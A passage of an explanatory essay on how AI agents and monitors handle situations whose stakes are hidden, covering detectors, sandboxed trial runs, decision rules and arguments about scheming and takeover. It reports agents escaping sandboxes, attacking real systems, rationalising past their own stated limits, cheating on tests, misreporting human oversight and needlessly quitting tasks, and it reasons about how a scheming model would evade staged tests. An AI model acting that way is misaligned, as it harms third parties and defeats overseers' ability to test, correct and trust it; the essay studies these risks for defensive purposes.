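where o_t is the actual observation and ô_t⁽¹⁾ to ô_t⁽ᴺ⁾ are N predictions of it, which the models made Δ steps earlier. An alarm goes off when the accumulated errors exceed a threshold.

The detectors had some success, but Danesh and Fern saw a lot of room for improvement. Later work includes detectors such as *DEEDEE* (2025) and benchmarks such as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026). A detector that predicts Δ steps ahead needs at least Δ steps to respond. Predicting further ahead helps with slow changes, such as gradual sensor drift, so catching them may require a longer delay.

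Wind pushes a robot off course before it falls, which gives the detector time to respond, but a database command may give no such warning. FLUSHDB returns the same confirmation from a practice copy and from the live records, so the prediction is correct both times. The difference appears later, when customers can't log in. Similarly, 15 outside systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package, which would not have happened in a sealed exercise, but they could install it only after it was public.

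Another approach is to estimate whether an action can be undone, for example by training a model on recorded sessions to tell which of two observations came first. If the model is confident about the order, as it would be with a whole vase and a broken one, the step between them is probably irreversible. If either observation can follow the other, the step is probably reversible.

Such a model would wrongly learn from practice sessions that emptying a database is reversible. Developers routinely empty a practice database and load it again, so full and empty states alternate in the records. Emptying the live database might be permanent, but the observations are the same.

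### Trying an action before it counts

These detectors would be more useful if they could judge an action's effects before it happened, and a language model could be used to predict them. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guards that block an action if its predicted consequences look unsafe. On computer-based work tasks, the guard raised the safety score of an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100 and lowered its task completion only from 83.6 to 82.4. With GLM-5.3-Flash, safety rose by 10 points but completion fell by 8. Averaged over four models, the guarded agents used about six times as many tokens on these tasks as unguarded ones.

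The predictions may not account for all of the safety gain. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant text, the Qwen agent's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. A guard can evidently raise a safety score just by hindering the agent. Several of the prediction models also missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the immediate action.

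A trial run can provide better evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs each shell command in an isolated container with no network access. Caper records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, and a language model compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and otherwise restores the container to its earlier state.

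In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a project, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". In one folder, this deletes only temporary files, but in another, whose build instructions are different, it deletes the source code and its history. Anyone who reads only the request and the command can't tell the two cases apart, so this is a small-scale stakes shift.

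Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command. Without any approval system, 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With auto mode, for which they used an OpenAI model as the classifier, 62.7 percent did. They also varied what Caper's approving model received.

| Evidence given to the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
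|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With predicted effects, the model prevented the most harm but was too uncertain to allow the harmless twins. It was selective only with observed effects. The timing of the evidence also matters. Another system in the comparison showed the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and left the agent to undo them. Of the 36 runs in which the agent undid nothing, 33 ended in harm.

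A trial run shows only what happens inside the container. Caper cuts off the network because nobody can recall a message or reverse a deletion on someone else's server. If a command would empty a database on another machine, the trial shows only an attempted connection to an address, and the approving model again needs information about whether that address is live. A tool might also behave differently in the real run, or detect the sandbox and delay the harm.

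*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks proposed actions against formal rules and trusted evidence, such as the current state of an order or an earlier authorization. The guard doesn't rely on the agent's account of its situation, but someone must have correctly recorded the fact that matters.

### Which stakes shifts each method can detect

The answer depends on how plain the trace is and on whether it appears in the material that the method uses.

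| Method | No trace in the agent's input | Faint trace | Plain trace that the agent disregards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for high-stakes text | No | Unlikely, unless developers train it on sessions labeled live or practice | Sometimes, if the wording sounds serious |
| Action classifier | No, though it may block the action regardless of the stakes | Unlikely | Yes, if the trace is in a user's message or a command |
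| Transcript monitor | No | Possibly, over a long session | Yes, unless it adopts the agent's explanation |
| Detector of unexpected effects | Only if the effects differ, and perhaps after the harm | Only if the effects differ, and perhaps after the harm | Only if the effects differ, and perhaps after the harm |
| Trial run | Yes, if the difference shows inside the sandbox | Yes, if the difference shows inside the sandbox | Yes, if the difference shows inside the sandbox |

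A trial run can help even when nothing in the agent's input indicates high stakes, because it produces evidence the agent didn't have. But it would not reveal that an engineer had switched a familiar address from the practice database to the live one overnight, because the report would show an attempted connection to the same address as the day before.

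## What protects people when neither the model nor the monitor knows the stakes?

Suppose an engineer has pointed a familiar practice address at the live database, and nothing the agent or its monitor can read reveals the change. The company can still protect its customers' records if it has set up its systems so that a mistaken command does little damage. Developers can also train or instruct agents to avoid certain actions even when nothing seems to be at stake.

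### Safeguards outside the text

In the earlier notation, expected harm is the sum of P(x) · π(a | x) · P(z | x) · H(a, z). A detector lowers it by changing π(a | x), the agent's choice of action, so its success depends on what x contains. Four other measures work without anyone having to interpret the session. Separate credentials and network isolation lower P(z | x), the chance that a session reaches a live system. Backups and spending limits lower H(a, z), the harm an action does once it reaches one.

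The simplest protection is a practice login that works only on the practice database. If an engineer redirects the practice address to the live database, the agent gets a login error and the reset never runs. The Valkey agents lacked this protection because a single connection gave them access to both databases. The protection also fails if the engineer copies the live password into the practice settings, which is a tempting way to stop the login errors.

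Backups worked well in the same experiments, where Cassandra's automatic snapshots let Kaya and colleagues recover everything their agents had destroyed in that database. A company that copies its database every night loses at most a day's changes if an agent empties it, provided the agent's account can't delete the copies too. A prepaid card with $50 on it limits a purchasing agent's mistakes to $50, although a thousand agents with a card each could still lose $50,000. Neither backups nor spending limits help with a leaked medical record.

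A dry run gives the agent new information by reporting what a command would change without changing it. If staging is supposed to hold ten thousand records and the reset would delete four million, something is wrong. The count doesn't help if staging is as large as production.

After the hacking incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models without the usual filters to use a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection goes to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside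 a second sandbox.

A second layer helps most when it can't fail for the same reason as the first. If two layers fail independently, each in one evaluation out of 100, both fail in one out of 10,000. If both read the same settings file, one typo can disable them together, and the rate at which both fail may be closer to one in 100.

### How often actions are irreversible

Having people confirm every action would take a lot of time, so a company might require confirmation only for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common these are, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of Anthropic's models. About 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions,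 and 73 percent seemed to have a human involved in some way.

At that rate, one call in 125 would need confirmation. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, an agent would have a 55 percent chance of making at least one in 100 calls. In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers' messages. The sample also overrepresents long software tasks with repeated file edits.

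These figures reflect Claude's classification of each call from its context. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data, and its method doesn't distinguish live systems from tests. The company can't tell whether the financial trades Claude orders take place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. So even the company that runs the model often doesn't know z. The 0.8 percent may include harmless deletions in tests and omit routine-looking commands that destroyed live tables. The 73 percent is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

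Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible", because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. A bank may be unable to cancel a mistaken transfer, but the recipient can send the money back. A company that used this standard would ask for confirmation less often, though somebody would have to judge in advance which losses it could adequately repair.

### When the label is wrong

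A company can also tell the agent which systems are live, through a server's label or a line in the prompt. This moves z into x, but the label may be false, as it was when Anthropic's prompts said there was no internet access. Anthropic thinks this statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real, in which case the false label was worse than no label.

A label can also stop being true. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown vulnerability, so calling that sandbox sealed would have been accurate only at first. Anthropic checked its recent evaluations and found that models had used several sandbox misconfigurations, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

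Anthropic therefore advises evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions. If evaluators tell an agent "You do not have internet access" and somebody has left a connection open, the statement is false, and an agent that finds the connection has to explain the contradiction. An agent can follow "You should not access the internet" without knowing z, because the instruction applies whether the connection is open or closed.

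### Deciding under uncertainty

No set of instructions covers every case, so an agent sometimes has to decide for itself whether to act. The test applied earlier to Mythos 5's attack works for any such decision. Let p be the probability that the situation is real, and suppose that acting gains G either way and costs L if the situation is real. Acting then has an expected result of G − pL and stopping has a result of zero, so the agent should act only if

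p < G / L.

The agent that found a genuine security certificate correctly put the probability of a real system at 4.8 percent. If G is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is 1 percent. Acting has an expected result of 1 − 0.048 × 100 = −3.8, so the agent should stop, even though it is probably in a simulation. In 1,000 such situations, acting every time would gain 1,000 and lose 4,800 in the 48 that were real.

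A "practice" label that is right 98 percent of the time isn't accurate enough for an action with this ratio of loss to gain. If 2 percent of the sessions labeled "practice" are live and the agent has no other evidence, the same calculation gives an expected result of −1 for acting.

Asking is often better than stopping. Suppose the agent can find out whether the system is real by sending a question that costs c. It then acts only in simulations, for an expected result of

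(1 − p) · G − c = 0.952 − c.

A quick question preserves nearly all of the gain. In the Valkey example, the agent could ask the developer which database the connection reaches, which works as long as the developer checks instead of answering from memory.

Inaction can do harm too. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, discusses a simulated task in which a user reports a fire and asks the agent to dispatch the most suitable unit. Refusing could be one of the least safe responses. If doing nothing costs C when the situation is real, the agent should act when

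G > p · (L − C).

When letting the building burn is worse than sending the wrong unit, C is larger than L, and the agent should act at any value of p.

One weakness of the rule is that the agent estimates p itself. When Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, 225 of 300 answers indicated that it would not. In 210 of those 225 cases it continued anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing its plan. A model that reasons this way can push p below any threshold. Developers can limit the problem by setting a minimum p for dangerous actions or forbidding those actions outright. If L is 10,000 times G, the threshold is 0.01 percent, and an agent would struggle to justify an estimate that low from the text of a session.

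Five times during its attack, Mythos 5 saw evidence that its target was a real system and remarked that its next step would work whether or not the target was real. None of these steps was itself harmful. A cautious agent would also consider both cases, but would ask whether the step was acceptable in each.

### Permission to stop

An agent that decides to stop needs a way to do so. In one set of replays, Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending its task and told it that it could use the command if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible, with no penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the replays started at the point where the model discovered that its target had shut down, it quit within four turns in 100 percent of them. When they started later, after the model had deliberated about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40 percent.

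The two results measure somewhat different things. At the earlier point the target was gone, so the model had the excuse for quitting that the instructions described. Quitting there shows that the model would accept failure, which removes a motive for attacking strangers, but it doesn't show that the model was worried about harming them. The exit was less effective at the later point, when the model had already started looking for a way around the problem.

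The command to abandon an exercise also has to work. When the early version of Opus 4.6 first tried to abandon its exercise, a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. Anthropic now recommends confirming that each exercise has a solution before running it, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. In one version, a model that found an error in the task could end its run immediately by submitting a short phrase requesting human intervention. This exit cut the cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Cheating on a programming test is very different from attacking a company, and these models are over a year old, but the exit helped without any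 retraining.

### Prompting agents to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tried something similar on tasks resembling ordinary office and household requests. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates bank accounts, medical records, door locks and other tools. Most of the requests are innocent but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and if the agent guesses which Alice Smith the user means, it could let the wrong person in.

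The researchers tested twelve models with three prompts. The ordinary prompt didn't mention quitting. Another allowed the agent to quit at any time, which raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The strictest prompt listed situations in which the agent had to quit, such as when it needed more information to act safely, and raised the average score by 0.40. The table compares the ordinary and strictest prompts for four of the models.

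| Model | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Tasks quit under the strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The prompt didn't help the small Llama model, which never quit. GPT-5 ended up nearly as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet while quitting about a sixth as often, so quitting can't be the only way to score well. Plaut, who worked on the study, points out that the study had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning the option to quit. Some of the improvement may have come from the emphasis on safety alone.

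The strictest prompt included the condition that the agent "cannot rule out negative consequences" for any of its possible actions. Read literally, this sets a threshold of p = 0, which an agent could hardly ever meet. The models evidently applied it more loosely. A prompt that mentioned the size of the possible loss would be closer to the expected-loss rule and would give an agent less reason to abandon trivial tasks.

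### Training for caution

Developers can also train models to be cautious, though later training might remove that caution. Studies of chatbots have repeatedly found that further training erodes a model's refusals, and Plaut expected the same for agents. Plaut trained four small open-weight models on half of the ToolEmu tasks and tested them on the other half. The training used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model toward the better of two recorded attempts at the same task.

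All four models started out unsafe and typically acted at the first opportunity. In one example, a user asked for "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug for a patient, and the agent made up a dose of 1,500 milligrams and wrote it into the medical record. After safety training, the same model asked which dose the user wanted.

Plaut then trained the safer models to be helpful and calculated how much of the safety gain survived:

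persistence = [safety(S, H) − safety(H)] / [safety(S) − safety(H)].

Here S stands for training on safety only, H for training on helpfulness only, and S, H for training on safety and then helpfulness. The value is 1 if the second stage undid none of the gain and 0 if it undid all of it. The average was 0.84. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived the safety training.

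This is encouraging, but the models had at most 14 billion parameters and the study used a single benchmark. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would make any earlier training look durable.

Anthropic compared a much more capable model, the released Mythos 5, with a version given extra exercises in respecting boundaries. Both started from the same point midway through training, when the model averaged 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning. The score then fell by 1.1 points in the released model and by 2.4 points in the version given the exercises. The scale measures reasoning in simulated scenarios, and a model that reasons more honestly may still act recklessly.

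Training can also make a model more reckless. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In a simulation based on the AISI incident, they told the model that it had real internet access and that only the evaluation's own targets were in scope. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack. The trained model attacked outside systems even after describing them as real, so a better estimate of p would not have helped.

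### What caution costs

The most obvious drawback is needless stopping. In the example with a 4.8 percent chance that the situation is real, an agent that follows the rule stops in 952 of every 1,000 cases where acting would have been harmless, to avoid the 48 where it would have caused harm. Bonagiri and colleagues found that their strictest prompt lowered helpfulness by only 0.03 points on average, but this probably understates the loss. They appear to have used ToolEmu's standard helpfulness score, which, as Plaut later noticed, essentially measures whether the agent completed the task safely, so an agent loses little by quitting when it would otherwise have acted unsafely.

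When Plaut removed the references to safety from the score, a trade-off between safety and helpfulness became clear. Across all the ways of training the four models, changes in safety accounted for 77 percent of the variation in changes in helpfulness, and gains in one generally went with losses in the other. Even training on both together didn't avoid the trade-off. But some of the recorded attempts, including those by GPT-5.1, scored well on both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The best approach was usually to look up the missing information and then act. Offering the user clear options without acting typically scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while an outright refusal scored 3 and 0.

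Agents already ask questions in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11 percent of its stops were to get approval before acting. The study doesn't establish whether it stopped at the right moments.

A cautious agent may also do badly on tests of dangerous abilities and so look safer than it is. Suppose it could solve 80 percent of a set of hacking exercises but abandons 30 percent of its runs, regardless of difficulty. Evaluators would record a success rate of 56 percent. They could correct for this by counting only finished runs, but the corrected figure will be too high if the agent tends to abandon the hardest exercises.

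Precise permission should reduce this problem, because an agent that knows which machines it may attack has little reason to hesitate over them and can still refuse to attack others. Anthropic's guidance asks for every prompt to state the permitted targets and actions. There is also some evidence that letting an agent opt out of a task needn't hide much of its ability. *ImpossibleBench* found that this option caused only a relatively small drop in performance on the original, solvable tasks.

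Asking people to confirm actions can cause approval fatigue, which Anthropic describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Asking less often might help, but Anthropic's paid testers let most dangerous commands through even early in a session. People may judge larger decisions more carefully. According to Hyrax, a software vendor that summarized Anthropic's data, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. Many of the rejected plans probably conflicted with users' preferences and posed no danger, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

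As users gain experience, they tend to approve less in advance and interrupt more. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, and that people need to be able to step in when it matters. That is reasonable for a long job that goes wrong gradually. But a command like FLUSHDB finishes before anybody can interrupt it, so a person has to step in beforehand or rely on a backup.

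Strong safeguards can also make a product unpleasant to use. Anthropic notes that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. The company faced a similar choice when it trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of the boundary exercises and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazier. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released that version.

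Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. It no longer believes they were particularly responsible for the laziness, and it thinks removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad conduct. The employees' preference may have had another cause, because the released version had also trained with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Such a penalty makes an agent more pleasant to work with, but it could also discourage the agent from asking necessary questions, such as which database to empty.

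## What if the highest stakes cannot be rehearsed?

Backups let people recover from most mistakes, and practice logins let an agent make mistakes where they do no harm. Several writers on AI risk argue that neither kind of protection will work against the worst outcome they foresee, in which AI systems far more capable than humans permanently take control from them. Developers can't safely test whether a system would take control if it could, and people who had lost control couldn't retrain it afterward.

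The argument has four premises:

1. Developers train and test a model in situations where it cannot cause a catastrophe.
2. Some later situation will give it an option that could cause one.
3. Good behavior without such an option does not establish good behavior with it.
4. The first failure may be irreversible.

If all four are true, a developer who relies on the model's good behavior is trusting something nobody has tested, and may not get a second attempt. That doesn't mean the model will fail. Carlsmith, a philosopher, points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that we can trust a friend not to kill us even if they have never had the chance to, and that the first crewed moon landing succeeded.

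The argument that an untested system is probably dangerous also depends on a claim that writers on AI risk call instrumental convergence. Power is useful for a very wide range of goals, so a system whose goals are somewhat wrong may still have a reason to seize it. That is why these writers worry about power-seeking in particular, rather than other strange things an AI might do in a new situation.

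### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that developers can learn a lot from weak systems but must get a dangerously capable one right on the "first critical try", because a failure would kill everyone. He thinks researchers would solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

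Developers usually train a model by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the model. This can't work for actions that kill or deceive the people doing the scoring, so good behavior has to carry over from safer conditions. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only when a system really could defeat its creators. Developers could stage an imitation of that opportunity and train the system not to take it, but he expects this to produce shallow fixes that would fail in a much more capable system. Creating future problems early helps only if developers forecast the right ones, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work later.

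Much of the support for this pessimism comes from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans entirely for reproduction, and humans then invented contraception. But this is a single case, and evolution could not inspect its products or plan ahead.

### When mistakes are affordable

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes how low stakes would make the problem much easier. Stakes are low when no small set of decisions matters much, so developers need only worry about the model's average behavior over a long period. When inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but developers keep retraining it on the new cases, and it adapts before anything irreversible happens.

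Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and let k be the delay in retraining, measured in decisions. Over T decisions, the aim is for the model's total shortfall, compared with a model that behaves as intended, to be at most

C · ρ · k · √T,

where C is a constant. Researchers can prove bounds like this for simple kinds of learning. For neural networks, Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar.

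Suppose C is 1, a bad decision costs at most $1, and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the shortfall is at most $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million, it is at most $1 million, or 1 cent per decision. But if one decision can cost $1 billion, the bound over a million decisions is $100 trillion. The bound still holds, but it allows losses too large for learning from mistakes to be affordable.

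By this standard, emptying a company's database is a high-stakes mistake only if there is no recent backup. But low stakes per decision don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world in which any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand what each step does, they could still lose control gradually.

### Dangerous inputs

Carlsmith calls a situation a "dangerous input" if it gives an AI an option with a non-trivial chance of permanently disempowering humanity. The AI has to reject such options even though developers could only train and test it on safe inputs, a challenge Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes."

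Carlsmith uses "input" more broadly than the earlier sections do. It covers the AI's whole situation, including its history and abilities as well as the text it reads, so in the earlier notation it includes both x and z. A situation is dangerous if the model can take some action a for which H(a, z) is catastrophic. Such a situation is new in the options it gives the model, even though the text may be entirely familiar.

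Danger therefore need not begin with a product's release, since a training environment with a way out can be dangerous and a closely supervised release can be safe. The hacking exercises that reached real companies in 2026 were tests, so the first premise describes what developers intend, which is not always what happens.

The stakes can also rise because the model has changed. A chat window that is harmless with today's model might be dangerous with one that is far better at manipulating people, even if the user types the same words. As models become more capable, there are fewer situations in which developers can safely test them. In a talk in September 2025, Carlsmith therefore advised developers never to increase a model's capabilities and its options at the same time. They should first make it more capable in a setting where it can't do serious harm, study it there, and only then give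 it more options.

### Failing to notice, or waiting

A well-meaning model can cause a disaster because it doesn't notice that the stakes have changed. The agent that runs FLUSHDB on the live database is trying to reset staging, and it might well stop if it knew which database it was connected to. A model with harmful aims could be waiting for the stakes to change, and notice when they do. It would behave well while it expected any misbehavior to be caught, and act on its aims once it expected to succeed. Carlsmith calls this scheming and considers it the hardest part of the problem. Nuclear engineers also have to prevent accidents, but they don't have to worry that a reactor will study their safety tests in order to pass them.

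Recognizing real stakes more reliably helps a well-meaning model take more care, but it can make a scheming model more dangerous. Suppose a scheming model tries to seize control in 10 percent of staged opportunities because it mistakes them for real ones. If its mistakes are independent, 50 staged opportunities have a 99.5 percent chance of exposing it. If it improves until it is fooled only once in 1,000 times, the same tests have about a 5 percent chance of exposing it. It will also recognize more of the real opportunities.

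A developer who doesn't know a model's aims can't tell whether training it to recognize live systems makes it safer. Separate credentials and access limits avoid this problem because they restrict what the model can do regardless of its aims or beliefs.

Some failures would fit neither description. Carlsmith compares them to the way power corrupts people. Someone may sincerely believe they would never take bribes, then become president and start taking them. A model could similarly recognize a dangerous option and take it without having planned to. The 2026 hacking incidents weren't clear examples of scheming either, since Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own.

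### Raising the stakes in steps

A natural reply is that the stakes can be raised gradually, rather than going straight from harmless tests to catastrophic options. A company could let an agent control $100, then raise the limit tenfold at a time, reaching $100 million after six increases. If the agent has a flaw that first appears at $10,000, the company loses at most that much each time and can correct the flaw before raising the limit again. Each level would be low-stakes in Christiano's sense if it lasts long enough for problems to appear.

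Carlsmith gives a deliberately silly example of why this could work. Suppose an AI can press a button for extra computing power, which would help with almost any task, and developers want it never to press the button when talking to fans of the Miami Dolphins, a football team. They have no Dolphins fans to test it on, but they can train it not to press the button with other people, then check that it still refuses with fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, whom they left out of the training. If it still refuses, they have little reason to expect a different result with Dolphins fans.

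The inference is good because one group of fans is much like another. But Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI's step from having no chance of taking over to having a real one may not resemble any step that developers can study safely. In the $100 example, the company can survive every loss up to the last level. If some later level makes an irreversible loss possible, there is still a first time at that level.

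Small steps also do less to expose a scheming model, whose best plan may be to behave perfectly until the last step. A schemer is then about as likely as a trustworthy model to have a spotless record, so the record does little to distinguish them. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned AI might decline a real opportunity because it expects a better one later.

But waiting is risky for the schemer. If the company has a 30 percent chance at each step of replacing it with a model that has different aims, its chance of surviving six steps is about 12 percent. It might prefer to try something smaller earlier, when people could still catch it and recover. This reason to act early disappears if its successors are likely to share its aims.

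Competition may also prevent developers from taking small steps. Yudkowsky expects five other developers to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He also expects that rapid capability gains will break several safety properties at once, which would leave little time to learn from each failure.

The case for gradual exposure would be stronger if failures at one level regularly predicted those at the next, and if corrections kept working as the limits rose. It would be weaker if corrections didn't carry over to higher levels, or if models with long clean records suddenly failed after a modest increase in the limits. We would learn much less from an uneventful record alone, for the reason just given.

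### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that society would hand over such options so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organizations adopt AI slowly where errors have serious consequences. They had previously collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used modern language-model architectures. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how fast companies could expand their trials.

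Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone gives it consequential decisions. For example, a robot that shoplifted when asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would never get control of a factory. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and would put the main defenses outside the model. One reason, which also bears on stakes shifts, is that a model asked to write a persuasive email doesn't receive the information needed to distinguish marketing from fraud.

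Slow adoption gives us more time, but a record of reliability in less critical work is inadequate evidence according to the third premise. It would expose the clumsy robot but might miss a model that behaved well in order to be promoted.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also shows that institutions can be wrong about reliability. Hospitals are cautious organizations, but they used a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had looked accurate only in the developer's internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. Its predictions relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made them of little use for warning that doctor.

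AI systems sometimes gain access that no institution granted them. Nobody decided to let Claude attack real companies or to let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) responds to such events by seeking a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes two of their more basic claims, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI systems is enough even if they are not aligned.

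At the talk, an audience member raised the related objection that people have long coexisted with other adaptive things, such as viruses. Carlsmith replied that a virus doesn't anticipate the work of vaccine researchers or infiltrate their laboratories. The disagreement is partly about how capable and strategic future systems will be, which past rates of adoption can't settle.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will look better if organizations keep withholding serious authority from a system until it has a long record in similar work. Anthropic estimated that only about 0.8 percent of its customers' tool calls were irreversible, which is loosely consistent with this, although the figure doesn't account for how much harm each call could do. The prediction will look worse if agents gain broad control of payments or infrastructure within months of release. Serious incidents that begin with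 access nobody granted also count against it, and several have already happened.

### Refusing certain actions regardless

A model that can't observe the stakes might not need to know them if it rejects certain kinds of action however high the stakes are. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that developers should aim for this. An AI that aims to bring about a particular future has a reason to seek power, but one that checks whether an action involves lying can reject the lie without calculating where it would lead.

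Such a disposition may not need to be perfect. Carlsmith compares it to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which a program can do well even if its concept of a cat differs slightly from ours. Asking the program for the most catlike image possible would be more likely to expose the difference. Similarly, an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that nearly matches honesty, may still refuse to tell the lies that matter. Carlsmith notes that current models already extend good behavior to many new situations, and argues that pessimists have to explain why this would fail in the dangerous ones in particular. When the essay appeared, Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic but was not writing on its behalf.

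One serious difficulty is that an AI pursuing a goal may find a route that its prohibitions don't cover. In Carlsmith's example, an AI never steals, but only because it dislikes breaking locks, and then it encounters an electronic lock, which that dislike may not cover. Another is giving the prohibition the right weight. If it is too weak, a large enough reward will override it, and if it is absolute, the AI may become so preoccupied with avoiding violations that it is useless. Yudkowsky thinks training of this kind is like teaching a system good at arithmetic that 222 + 222 is 555. The system might learn the exception, but the rest of what it knows will work against that exception.

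The approach also works only when an action looks wrong in itself. Copying oneself out of a laboratory or sabotaging research usually does, and Carlsmith expects most catastrophic behavior to be similarly flagrant. But running FLUSHDB doesn't look wrong in itself, and an agent can't refuse every reset and still do its job. It needs a more modest rule, such as checking the connection before every irreversible deletion.

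Developers can test this reply without real danger. They could train a model to refuse some prohibited shortcuts, leave others out of the training, and then raise the reward for taking the untrained ones. It would support Carlsmith if the model also refused the untrained shortcuts, even for much larger rewards, and Yudkowsky if it gave in as the reward grew or refused only the shortcuts it was trained to refuse. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay in scope lost much of its effect after a single turn, which is a discouraging sign that prohibitions may not stay effective for long.

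### More realistic tests

The last reply is that a good enough test makes the third premise false. The total variation bound helps to show when. A model, like a detector, can respond only to x. If TV is now the distance between what it reads in safe situations and in dangerous ones, then

|P(harmful act | dangerous) − P(harmful act | safe)| ≤ TV.

If the total variation distance between the inputs in tests and those in dangerous situations is zero, the model must misbehave equally often in both. Tests are therefore most informative when no detector can distinguish the two, because the model can't behave well only in tests. But even at a distance of 0.02, a model that never misbehaves in tests could misbehave in 2 percent of dangerous situations.

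Some opportunities are very hard to imitate. Carlsmith mentions a world where someone has factored RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge to codebreakers. A tester who doesn't have the factors can't fake them, since the model could check them by multiplying. A schemer that waited for such a sign would pass every test that lacked it. Carlsmith suggests that researchers might instead alter a model's internal picture of the world directly, but doesn't think we can count on staged opportunities to reveal scheming.

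Sometimes safe and dangerous situations are indistinguishable. Suppose a company can block harmful actions in only one session in 20, chosen at random, and the model can't tell which. Those sessions are then representative of the rest. But an average of 19 attacks get through before the company blocks one. That may be tolerable for spam, but not for an irreversible catastrophe.

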